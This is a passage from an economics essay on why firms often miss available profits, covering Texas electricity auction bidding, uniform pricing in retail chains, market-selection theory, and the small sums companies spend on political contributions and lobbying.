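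Suppose the grid needs 600 megawatts more than planned, and a firm's rivals together offer 15 megawatts for every dollar of the price. At price *p*, this leaves 600 − 15*p* megawatts for the firm. If its own power costs $20 a megawatt-hour, its hourly profit is (*p* − 20)(600 − 15*p*). Profit is highest at $30, where the firm sells 150 megawatts and earns $1,500.

The firm has to bid before it knows how much the grid will need, but one schedule can cover every case. If the grid needs 450 megawatts, the best price is $25 and the firm should sell 75 megawatts. If it needs 750, the best price is $35 and the firm should sell 225. The firm can sell the right amount in each case by offering 15 megawatts for every dollar the price rises above $20.

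If the firm offers only 1 megawatt for every dollar above $20 and the grid needs 600 megawatts, the price rises to $38.75, but the firm sells fewer than 19 megawatts and earns about $352, less than a quarter of what it could have earned. Many firms in Texas made this mistake. In one auction, Guadalupe Power Partners offered no extra power until the price reached $33, although one of its units could produce it for $28.

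Some firms had already contracted to sell more than they planned to produce, which made them buyers in the auction and gave them a reason to want a low price. The contracts were secret, so Hortaçsu and Puller inferred each firm's position from the point where its bids crossed its costs. They then calculated how much of the available profit each firm earned:

**share earned = (actual profit − profit from staying out) ÷ (best possible profit − profit from staying out)**

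They did this for weekday evenings when no transmission line between regions was congested. The hourly profits in the table are what each firm earned, or could have earned, beyond what it would have made by staying out.

| Firm | Best possible hourly profit | Actual hourly profit | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
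| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | $185 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |
| South Texas Electric Cooperative | $298 | $8 | 3% |

Two firms did worse than if they had stayed out. Larger firms generally earned a larger share, but TXU earned half the share that Reliant did despite owning more generating capacity, and Bryan, a small city utility, also did better than TXU.

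Most of these firms probably did much better in their main business. If they sold their contracted power as profitably as possible, the average firm earned about 80 per cent of its total potential profit. This is an upper limit, because Hortaçsu and Puller could not see the contract prices.

### The rule that TXU could have used

The best possible profit in the table depends on bids that no firm could see in advance. But the grid operator published the total of all bids two days after each auction, and a firm could subtract its own bids to find its rivals' combined bids. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule in which a firm assumes that its rivals will bid as they did three days ago and makes the best response. The rule would have earned TXU $3,056 an hour, or about 97 per cent of the best possible profit. Every firm in the table except Reliant would have gained substantially from it.

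The rule needed only public data and a fairly simple program, but someone had to devise it, write the program and monitor it. A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that a basic bidding desk cost about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The smallest firms could not have recovered that cost. The city utility in Denton, for example, could have gained at most $31 an hour, or about $270,000 a year, so it was right not to open a desk.

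The cost of a desk explains much less about the firms in the middle. Guadalupe missed out on about $2,240 in each of the evening hours studied. If it missed out on a quarter as much in an average hour, that comes to $4.9 million a year, more than the cost of setting up a desk and running it for the first year.

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, used data on twelve of the firms to estimate that bidding well instead of staying out was worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year to each firm. That looked like enough to pay for a desk, but the range includes profit that firms such as Reliant were already earning, and it treats every hour of the year like the evening hours. In their appendix, they put the profit that firms missed at between $1,000 and $4,000 an hour. The figures in the 2008 paper imply less, roughly $270 to $2,240 an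 hour for the same twelve firms. Even the lower range is above the $114 an hour it would cost to run a desk around the clock.

The cost of submitting a detailed schedule also could not explain much, since TXU used about 12 of the 40 points it was allowed and earned only 60 per cent of what it could have earned with 12 evenly spaced ones. Collusion was unlikely too, because the small firms sold almost nothing and the large ones would have had to pay them to take part.

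### What the larger firms had

When the researchers visited some of the firms in 2004, the bigger ones had large trading floors, custom software and several employees with doctorates. Traders at the smaller firms had less time for the auction, tended to specialize in running the power station, and did not seem to think in terms of the demand their rivals left for them.

Hortaçsu and colleagues measured this difference with a model that sorts bidders by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 bidder uses the auction only to cover its contracts. A level-1 bidder assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and chooses its best bid against them. Bidders at higher levels assume that their rivals are a mixture of the levels below their own. The smallest of the twelve firms had about an even chance of being at level 0, while the largest was at a high level.

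A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant provided a test that did not depend on the model. Losing about 2,300 megawatts of nuclear power made the remaining suppliers' output more valuable, so a firm watching its rivals should have offered its power on steeper terms. The three largest firms did so, and the three smallest did not. The small firms did adjust their bids when their own costs changed, so they were paying attention to the auction, but not to their rivals' supply.

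Larger firms seemed to bid better partly because of the people they could hire. Hortaçsu and colleagues searched LinkedIn and similar sites for the people who had run each firm's trading. Firms whose traders had a degree in economics, business or finance bid more skilfully, and once the model accounted for this, the link between size and skill became much weaker. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only twelve firms and relies on some guesswork about who held which job. It would explain why firms that could afford a basic trading desk still bid badly, since the expensive part may have been finding people who understood what the desk was for.

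Firms also needed resources to find out how much profit they were missing. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check afterwards how well they had bid, and that the economists' calculations were useful to them. Similarly, the seaweed farmers didn't track pod size, so they never saw evidence that it mattered.

### Slow learning

The evidence on whether small firms improved is mixed. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Hortacsu and Puller, 2005) reported that small firms' bids moved closer to the best bids over time. The 2008 paper estimated the improvement at about 3 percentage points of potential profit every 100 days. At that rate, Guadalupe would have needed about seven years to reach Reliant's share.

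The 2019 paper found less improvement. Small firms offered only about 1.5 megawatts more in the second year than in the first, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates of how far ahead firms were thinking hardly changed over the last six months of the period. The two papers use different measures over different periods, so both may be right, but neither suggests that a few thousand hourly auctions were enough for the small firms to learn to bid well.

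Their neglect was expensive for others too, because when a cheap power station offers little output, the grid operator has to use a more expensive one. In the auctions for which Hortaçsu and Puller had complete data, the extra power cost 27 per cent more to produce than it needed to. About four-fifths of that waste came from firms outside the six best bidders, and the rest came from the best bidders using their influence over the price. The calculation covers only 62 auctions, mostly early ones.

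### One price in every store

The Texas results suggest that a firm with a billion dollars in revenue should be able to afford good pricing. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most large American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price in every store. Their data cover 73 chains from 2006 to 2014, and their main analysis follows 1,365 products in the stores of 64 food chains.

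At the average food chain, customers' income per person is about $23,100 at a store near the bottom of the chain's range and $41,600 at one near the top. Richer customers are usually less sensitive to price, so a chain should charge them more. But within a chain, prices are less than half of one per cent higher at a store where income is $10,000 higher. Between chains, prices are about 4 per cent higher for the same difference in income.

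To find the best prices, DellaVigna and Gentzkow had to estimate how customers at each store respond to price. Stores sometimes change a price because local demand has changed, which would bias the estimate. So DellaVigna and Gentzkow used only the part of each price change that matched the same chain's price changes in other regions, since a chain-wide sale on orange juice probably has nothing to do with demand in one neighbourhood.

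If a 1 per cent price rise cuts a store's sales by *E* per cent, and *E* is the same at every price, the most profitable price is the cost of the product multiplied by *E*/(*E* − 1). In a typical chain, *E* is about 2.22 at a store at the 10th percentile of price sensitivity and 2.81 at one at the 90th. For a product that costs the chain $1, the best prices are therefore $1.82 and $1.55, a difference of about 17 per cent. Actual prices at such stores differ by 0.4 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn an extra $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store. That is a large sum for grocers, which usually keep only a few cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

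Chains seem to find a price that roughly suits their typical customer and then charge it in every store. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that price differences between chains were close to what their model predicted from the chains' average customers. When 114 stores in their data changed hands, prices soon followed those of the new owner, even though the neighbourhood had stayed the same.

An early draft by Della Vigna and Gentzkow (2017) found most support for managers' fixed costs as the reason chains charge uniform prices. That is hard to accept if fixed costs mean only salaries and software. A chain with 66 stores, the median for food chains, that lost $16.1 million a year would be losing about $244,000 a store, and a rough rule such as charging more in richer areas should cost far less than that. The 2019 version instead emphasizes managerial inertia, which includes both habit and the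 private costs of managers who keep little of the gain, but it doesn't claim to have settled the question.

### Could one price be the best policy?

The simplest objection is that a chain may not know which of its stores should charge more. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that stores of the same chain in a local market face quite similar customers, and that a retailer cannot easily tell the stores' price sensitivities apart using its own data. If that is right, part of the $16.1 million is profit that no manager could reliably find. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow's widest gaps are between stores in different kinds of neighbourhood, often in different regions, and they found that income predicts price sensitivity well. A chain could group its stores by income without estimating demand separately for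 each one.

A second defence, which managers and consultants often gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow, is that customers would resent finding the same soup cheaper at another branch and might lose trust in the chain. The researchers could not measure this effect directly, because it would appear over years and chains rarely vary their prices enough to reveal it. In rough terms, a chain that would gain $16.1 million, or 1.6 per cent of revenue, by varying its prices has sales of about $1 billion. The price sensitivities above imply that it keeps around 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, so it would have to lose about $40 million in sales, or 4 per cent, to cancel the gain. That is possible, though DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more.

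The hardest objection to answer is that uniform pricing can soften competition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's benchmark takes demand at each store as given, so it leaves out how rivals would respond if a chain started setting prices store by store.

Suppose two chains each have one town to themselves and share a third. A chain that charges *p* dollars in its own town sells 60 − *p* units there. In the shared town, each chain sells 64 units when their prices are equal, and a chain gains 4 units for every dollar by which it undercuts the other. Each unit costs $20. If both chains set a separate price for each town, they charge $40 where they are alone and $36 where they compete. A chain that commits to one price for both of its towns is less willing to cut that price to compete in the shared town, because it would also earn less in its own town. Its rival can see this, so it has less reason to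 cut its own price. The table shows a chain's profit under each combination when both chains choose their best prices.

| | Rival sets a price for each town | Rival charges one price |
|---|---|---|
| Chain sets a price for each town | 1,424 | 1,489 |
| Chain charges one price | 1,445 | 1,502 |

Charging one price is better for the chain whatever its rival does. The advantage is only about 1 per cent, and it depends on the two towns being fairly similar. If the best price in the town where the chain has no rival were 60 instead of 40, the chain would do better with separate prices.

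Yang Li, Brett Gordon and Oded Netzer found some evidence for this effect in the American digital camera market. They estimated in 2018 that two major chains would earn more with one national price, while a discount retailer would earn more with local prices. The result may not apply to supermarkets, because camera buyers can easily compare a few large chains, while supermarkets sell thousands of cheap items and face different rivals in each place. But it shows that a price that looks wrong for individual stores can be right for the whole chain.

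Food chains also carry nearly the same range of products in rich and poor areas. Inertia could explain this, since adapting the range takes work, but a chain that wants a consistent image would do the same. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that the degree of uniformity differs between products even within a food category, so a single explanation may not be enough.

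### Old cars at the price of new ones

Car rental companies also price uniformly, charging the same for a nearly new car as for one that has been driven for years. In a field experiment that Hortaçsu and colleagues cite, Sungjin Cho and John Rust (2010) found that rental companies could raise profits by charging less for cars with more miles and by keeping their cars longer. One discount schedule covers the whole fleet, so it costs very little per car, and the company doesn't have to estimate demand store by store.

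An invented example shows why a company should keep its cars longer and discount the older ones at the same time. The company buys cars for $24,000 and sells them after two years for $14,000, so each car loses $5,000 in value a year. If it kept them for four years and sold them for $8,000, the loss would fall to $4,000 a year. Customers will rent the older cars for the usual 200 days a year only if they are $4 a day cheaper. That discount costs the company $800 per car in each of the third and fourth years, or an average of $400 a year over the four years. Extra repairs add an average of $200 a year. The company still gains $400 a year on each car, or $4 million a year on a fleet of 10,000.

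If it kept the cars for four years but didn't offer the discount, many customers would go elsewhere. Losing 100 days of rental per car at $40 a day in each of the last two years would cost it an average of $2,000 a year, twice what it saved by keeping the car. If it offered the discount on second-year cars but still sold them after two years, it would give up rent and save nothing. A manager who tried either change alone would see profit fall, and could reasonably conclude that the old policy was right.

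## Competition: does it remove firms that ignore small gains?

The car rental company that sells its cars too early gives up $400 a year on each one, and its managers may never find out, but a rival might. A rival that earned the extra $400 per car could open more branches or cut its prices until the first company had to copy it or close. Friedman's "as if" defence relies on this pressure. How well the defence works depends on how much a firm can neglect before its rivals push it out, and how long that takes.

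### Survival takes a profit, not the largest profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) made the selection argument before Friedman, in a milder form. It argues that firms that earn a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, however they make their decisions. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf."

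He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car, each on a randomly chosen road, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the travellers will be a day later, although none of them planned anything. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, different travellers will get through.

The same reasoning lets an economist predict how an industry will respond to higher wages, even if every manager says that wages don't affect how many people he employs. Suppose one bakery uses 10 hours of labour and $100 of machinery a day, and another uses 5 hours and $150 of machinery. At $10 an hour, both spend $200. If the wage rises to $14, the first spends $240 and the second $220. If each sells $230 of bread a day, the first loses money and closes. The average bakery now uses less labour, though no owner changed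 how he makes bread. Alchian thought this could account for the facts in Lester's dispute with Machlup.

But a bakery that used 5 hours of labour and $130 of machinery would spend just $200 a day. If nobody has opened such a bakery, the one that spends $220 survives.

Some firms also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a hundred-year-old firm's age is weak evidence about its management unless we know how many similar firms started with it.

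Alchian didn't think managers really acted at random. He expected them to copy whatever successful firms had in common, such as a customary markup, and sometimes to innovate by accident when they copied badly. Copying spreads large and visible advantages better than small ones. An owner who sees a rival bakery earn 5 per cent more can copy its opening hours and window display without learning that the difference comes from its flour contract.

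He also expected managers to use trial and error, but doubted it would lead them to the best policy. A short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a car rental manager who tries one change at a time may reach a policy that no single change improves, even though a better policy exists. Managers also need to know whether a trial succeeded, which is difficult when costs and demand change in the meantime.

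### When selection would leave only maximizers

Other economists made stronger claims about selection than Alchian did. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms really compete, only those that optimize "almost or completely", through luck or skill, will survive in the long run. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined the conditions under which selection would have that result.

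For competition to select good practices, firms need stable routines. If a bakery earns a high profit this year because its owner happened to choose a good price, and next year she chooses another price at random, the bakery's growth does not make good prices more common. Genes carry useful traits from one generation to the next. Winter objected that Alchian had not explained what plays this role in firms, or how other firms could learn a profitable habit that the original firm's managers had not adopted deliberately.

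For competition to remove firms that ignore small gains, profitable firms also have to expand. A bakery owner who takes her profits home and is content with one shop puts no pressure on the bakery across town, however well she runs hers. In Winter's models, some developed with Richard Nelson, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable ones grow fastest and eventually dominate the market.

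Those models also assume that prices are fixed and that every firm has access to the same technology, so one kind of firm is always the most profitable. In a real market, growth can change which kind that is. Suppose some bakeries use gas ovens and others use electric ones. While gas is cheap, the gas bakeries earn more and expand, but their expansion may push up the price of gas until the electric bakeries earn more. Blume and Easley's earlier paper, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), found that when prices respond this way, the market may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

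Finally, selection can favour maximizers only if some firms are already maximizing.

Professional football meets hardly any of these conditions. A winning team can't expand by playing more games or opening branches in other cities, and a losing team stays in the league. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* describes a study of the draft, in which NFL teams take turns choosing new players. The economists Richard Thaler and Cade Massey concluded that a team should trade its first-round choices for a larger number of later ones. They explained this to the owner of the Washington team, who instead gave up other choices to move up the order and take a quarterback, Robert Griffin III. Griffin was often injured, and the team had a string of losing seasons. The injuries were partly bad luck, but the team would have stayed in the league even if the decision had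 been bad. This lack of selection helps explain how coaches could keep kicking on fourth down for decades.

### How long the better firm takes to win

Suppose two firms share a market, and the better one's sales always grow faster than the other's by a constant *g* a year. When the better firm has 10 per cent of the market, its sales are a ninth of its rival's. When it has 90 per cent, they are nine times its rival's. The ratio has to grow 81-fold, so:

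**years needed = ln 81 ÷ *g* ≈ 4.39 ÷ *g***

A firm with an advantage of 1 percentage point a year takes about 440 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the market. With an advantage of 10 points, it takes about 44 years.

Suppose the weaker firm earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, both firms reinvest all their profits, and sales grow in step with capital. A practice that raises profit by a tenth would then raise the firm's growth from 10 to 11 per cent a year.

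| Extra profit from the better practice | Growth advantage (points a year) | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% (charging 60 instead of 57 in the earlier example) | 0.056 | about 7,800 |
| 1% | 0.1 | about 4,400 |
| 10% | 1 | about 440 |
| 50% | 5 | about 88 |
| 100% | 10 | about 44 |

Even a large gain in profit can take decades to change market shares much. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median food chain could earn an extra 1.6 per cent of its revenue by pricing each store separately. If a chain keeps 3.2 cents of each dollar of sales, that would raise its profit by half, but it would still need 88 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of the market.

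Competition could work faster than the model predicts, because a better firm can borrow to expand or buy its rivals. A company that sells software, including AI agents, can also add customers much faster than one that has to build shops. But competition could also work more slowly, because the model assumes that the better firm keeps its advantage for the whole period, which few firms do for a century, and that its owners never take any money out. If both firms pay out half their profits, every figure in the last column doubles.

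Random variation can also keep competition from removing weaker firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes models in which competition takes a very long time to settle and weaker strategies often survive if they become established early. In another model, a firm's results depend on its skill and on luck that carries over from year to year. If extreme luck is common enough, the very best results eventually come more from luck than from skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. An advantage of 0.1 points a year would be hard to detect among ordinary changes in sales and too small to outweigh them.

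### Survivors that do not maximize profit

Alchian doubted that maximizing profit makes sense under uncertainty, since each action may lead to many different profits. He thought that judging an action by its average profit ignored the risk. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, used the usual definition, in which a firm maximizes the expected value of everything it will pay its owners, with later payments counting for less. They proved that such a firm is certain to fail eventually.

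In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around a positive average, and the firm goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Each dollar it keeps in reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but the owners have to wait longer for that dollar, and each additional dollar adds less safety than the last. A profit-maximizing firm therefore pays out nothing until its reserve reaches the level where more safety is no longer worth the wait, and then pays out everything above that level. Because the reserve never grows any larger, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm, and over an unlimited future such a run is certain to occur.

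A firm that pays out a fixed amount each year, and less than it earns on average, lets its reserve grow and may survive forever. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w*, and starts with a reserve of *y*:

**chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)**

Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and starts with $400,000.

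| Fixed yearly payout | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% |
| $80,000 | 33% |
| $50,000 | 63% |
| Nothing | 86% |

If the interest rate is 5 per cent, a profit-maximizing version of this firm would let its reserve grow to about $840,000 and pay out everything above that. It would be certain to fail eventually, but it would last about 110 years on average, and for roughly the first century it would be more likely to be in business than the firm that pays out $80,000. The maximizing policy is also worth more to the owners, at about $1.5 million compared with about $925,000.

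In Dutta and Radner's model, a cautious firm can attract investors if its business is unusually good. It can pay them the going rate of return and still have money left over for its manager's other aims, such as survival. They show that if enough firms can do this, nearly all the firms that remain after a long time will be ones that did not maximize profit, even if new firms keep arriving. The exception is a market in which anyone can instantly copy the most productive firm, without limit, because investors would then fund only profit maximizers. The model also leaves out takeovers, and a firm with a lot of spare cash is an attractive target.

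Dutta and Radner's survivors hold larger reserves than a maximizer would, which is different from ignoring small gains. Small gains help them survive. If the firm that pays out $80,000 found a saving worth $1,000 a year, its chance of surviving forever would rise from 33.0 to 34.3 per cent. That increase is small, so most firms that ignored the saving would have had the same outcome if they had taken it.

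Where only a few firms compete, a firm can also gain an advantage over its rivals by not maximizing profit. Dixon describes a result that economists have known since 1985, in which a firm that maximizes its sales earns more than one that maximizes its profit. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20. If both maximize profit, each makes about 26.7 units and earns about 711. If one firm's managers care only about revenue, that firm makes 40 units, and its rival's best response is to make only 20. The price falls to 40, and the firm that pursues revenue earns 800 while the profit maximizer earns 400. (In markets where firms compete by setting prices, Dixon notes, aggressive behaviour of this kind lowers profit instead.)

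Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* makes the related point that a firm can gain from spite, giving up some of its own profit to reduce a rival's by more. Suppose two firms each make 26.7 units, and one raises its output to 40 while the other doesn't react. The first firm's profit falls from 711 to 533, but its rival's falls from 711 to 356. If the less profitable firm is the one that closes, the first firm has improved its chances of survival by giving up a quarter of its profit. This limits Friedman's argument only for firms with enough market power to hurt their rivals, unlike a wheat farmer, who harms only himself by overproducing.

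### What happened to real plants

If selection were fast and thorough, plants that make the same thing would have similar productivity. In 2004 the economist Chad Syverson found large differences within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry made nearly twice as much output from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile.

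This doesn't mean that the weaker plant was neglecting half its possible output. Researchers usually measure output by its sales value, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive, and one with more skilled workers may look productive if the data count only their hours. The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that it was all waste. If two plants sold an identical product at the same price and the better one just covered its costs, the other would lose about 90 cents on every dollar of sales, which it could not do for long.

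Weak plants therefore probably have some protection, such as distance from their rivals or customers who prefer their version of the product. In support of this, Syverson found that productivity varied less in industries where customers could more easily switch producers, and that the typical plant in those industries was more productive.

The iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes had such protection for nearly a century, because ore is expensive to transport and no foreign producer competed for the steel mills nearby. In the early 1980s, during a deep steel slump, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. In a 2005 study, James Schmitz found that output per worker in the American and Canadian industries had changed little in the previous decade, then doubled within a few years. Output per unit of materials rose by more than half.

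Schmitz attributed most of the improvement to changes in work practices, which reduced overstaffing and kept machinery running longer. So it can't have come mainly from closing the worst mines, and the mines could have made these changes earlier without a new invention. Leibenstein could have called the old practices X-inefficiency, and Stigler could have called them easier work for the miners. On either account, the mines left a very large gain untaken for years, until a rival threatened to put them out of business.

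Economists have often found that plants in more competitive markets are more productive. The iron-ore case suggests that this can happen in two ways. Competition may close the weak plants or lead the surviving ones to improve. Suppose five plants have productivity of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, for an average of 100. If competition closes the weakest, the average rises to 105 and the best plant stays at 120. If competition instead adds 5 to every plant, the average also rises to 105, but the best plant rises to 125.

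In 2020 Matthew Backus studied American plants that make ready-mix concrete. Concrete sets too quickly to travel far, so each area is almost a separate market, and he could compare areas with many plants to areas with few. He found no evidence that competition closed more of the unproductive plants or moved more business to the productive ones. Instead, competition seemed to directly make individual plants more productive.

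Backus's results cover a single industry, and they do not prove that managers had been neglecting gains. He suggests, for instance, that plants in competitive markets may specialize more, which may not be profitable for a plant with few neighbours. But the results fit poorly with Friedman's argument, which relies on the replacement of weak firms. In both concrete and iron ore, the firms that remained seem to have changed what they did. That requires managers to notice the pressure and know how to respond, and a rival's price is easier to notice than a small saving that nobody else has taken.

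### How large a gain competition makes a firm take

Whether a firm can ignore a saving depends on how large the saving is relative to its profit per unit, and on whether its rivals make the same saving. Suppose the football makers studied by Atkin and colleagues sell a ball for $10 that costs $9.20 to make, and the new die would save 9 cents. If every rival adopts the die and passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $9.91. A maker that ignores the die still earns 71 cents a ball and can stay in business indefinitely.

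Now suppose competition has already driven the price down to $9.25, so that the same maker earns only 5 cents a ball. When its rivals adopt the die, the price falls to $9.16, and the maker loses 4 cents on each one. It has to adopt the die or find another saving.

In the textbook case of perfect competition, new firms can enter freely and copy the best methods, so profit falls to the minimum that owners need to stay in business. A firm with even slightly higher costs than its rivals then loses money. Dixon concludes that managers cannot settle for less than the maximum profit, except perhaps when all firms do so or when an owner is willing to cover the losses. In less competitive markets, he argues, managers can choose any decisions that are close enough to the best ones for the firm to survive.

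Suppose instead that the maker of the $10 ball ignores ten separate savings of 9 cents a ball, while its rivals make all ten and pass them on to customers. The price falls to $9.10, and the maker loses 10 cents a ball. But any two of the savings would lower its cost to $9.02 and make it profitable again, so it can go on ignoring the other eight.

Competition has even less effect when every firm ignores the same gain. If each food chain in a city charges the same price in all its stores, none is at a disadvantage for doing so. A firm can also cover losses in one activity with profit from another. Guadalupe Power Partners could keep bidding badly in the Texas balancing auctions as long as its other sales covered its costs.

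## Do firms pursue money and political influence at every opportunity?

Money and political influence help almost any business, while a better way to cut pentagons helps only football makers. Every business also needs to survive. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means like these. If firms seized every slight advantage in any area, they would probably do so in pursuing money and influence.

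### Why companies give so little to politicians

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns that year spent about $200 million, while the government made spending and regulatory decisions worth hundreds of billions. If contributions could buy favourable decisions, companies should have given far more.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found the same gap almost thirty years later in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*. Their industry figures include gifts from employees as well as companies.

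| Industry | Campaign contributions in 2000 | What the government provided |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts in 2000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports in 2000 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports under a 2002 law |

The defence figure exaggerates the gap, because a company that wins a contract still has to build the aircraft. Farm subsidies are closer to a gift. The most extreme case is the sugar subsidy. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that Congress would have ended it in 1985, by 210 votes to 203, if the industry had made no political contributions. The industry gave $192,000 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar it gave.

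Legal limits don't explain why companies gave so little. A company could not donate to candidates directly, but it could set up a political action committee (PAC). The PAC collected voluntary donations, mostly from the company's managers, and could give each candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle. The average corporate PAC contribution was $1,400, and only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the limit. Two-fifths of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

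Low returns on additional contributions are a better explanation for why firms don't give more. A company can earn a huge average return on its contributions and still gain little from the next dollar. A profit-maximizing company stops giving when the last dollar brings in only a dollar, however much the first ones earned. The sugar industry, for example, made contributions and won a vote 267 to 146, so extra money could have added little.

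The first dollars contributed may not have earned much either. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or went with less support for the donor's position. They also analyzed House members' scores for how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised it by more than 30. When they compared members only with their own records in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

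PACs often give to politicians who already agree with them, which can make contributions look more effective than they are. But almost all research on the effects of contributions covers recorded votes, so it could miss favours that politicians do for donors in the wording of bills.

Politicians can also manage without any one company's money. Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, in gifts averaging about $115. House candidates in safe seats got 46 per cent of their funds from PACs, but those in close races, who needed more money, got 31 per cent. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most giving is a form of consumption, like giving to charity. The 94 top executives they studied gave about 0.05 per cent of their pay, nearly the same share as the country as a whole.

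Free riding is another explanation. Suppose an industry has 20 equal firms, and an extra $1 million in contributions would raise the chance of a $100 million subsidy by four percentage points. The expected gain is $4 million, but each firm's share is only $200,000, so none will pay the $1 million alone. This could explain why farmers give so little. Free riding is a weaker explanation for defence, where one company may get most of a contract.

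The rules also created an agency problem, because managers funded PACs with their own money. A manager who owned 0.1 per cent of the company and gave $1,000 would break even only if the gift earned the company $1 million.

Companies may also fear a backlash, a possibility Ansolabehere and colleagues don't discuss. Campaigns must disclose their donors, so a company that gave ten times as much as its rivals could expect journalists to notice. Suppose a $1 million gift would bring in $3 million but carried a 1% chance of a boycott costing $300 million. The expected loss from the boycott is $3 million, which exceeds the $2 million net gain, so the gift isn't worth making. This risk could deter a company from giving a great deal, but it is a poor reason for giving nothing, since hardly anyone would boycott a company over $1,400.

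### What companies spend now

Contributions are a small part of what firms spend on politics. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that contributions partly buy access, a chance to make their case to a busy politician.

Both kinds of spending have grown. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, projected that the 2024 federal elections would cost at least $15.9 billion, about five times the total for 2000, while the American economy has not quite tripled since then. A 2010 Supreme Court decision also freed companies to spend unlimited sums on their own political advertising, so the evidence from 2000 may understate what they do today.

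Spending on federal lobbying reached a record $4.4 billion in 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* (2025). Bloomberg Government put the total for 2025 at about $5.3 billion. Some of the difference may come from how the two sources count spending, but lobbying increased. Even $5.3 billion is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of what the federal government spends in a year, so Tullock's puzzle remains.

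Much of the new lobbying was about tariffs. Filings on trade rose by 42 per cent in 2025, and one lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* said trade had suddenly become "a C-suite issue where the CEO was calling them." This resembles the bakery owner who called the mills only after a bad year, but it doesn't show that companies had been neglecting Washington. A profit maximizer would also lobby harder when tariffs became larger and easier to influence.

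Technology companies are also spending more on lobbying. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Nvidia spent $2.2 million from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, all company records. Apple also set a record, at $3.1 million, while Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021. These are small sums for companies with so much at stake in export controls and AI rules.

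Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* reports that dozens of AI-focused defence start-ups spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, while spending by the older companies Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics stayed flat. Their spending did not rise even though the president had asked for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion.

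### Refunds that nobody claims

A company that gives money to a politician can't be sure of getting anything for it. A tax refund is a much safer gain, because the company only has to file a correct claim.

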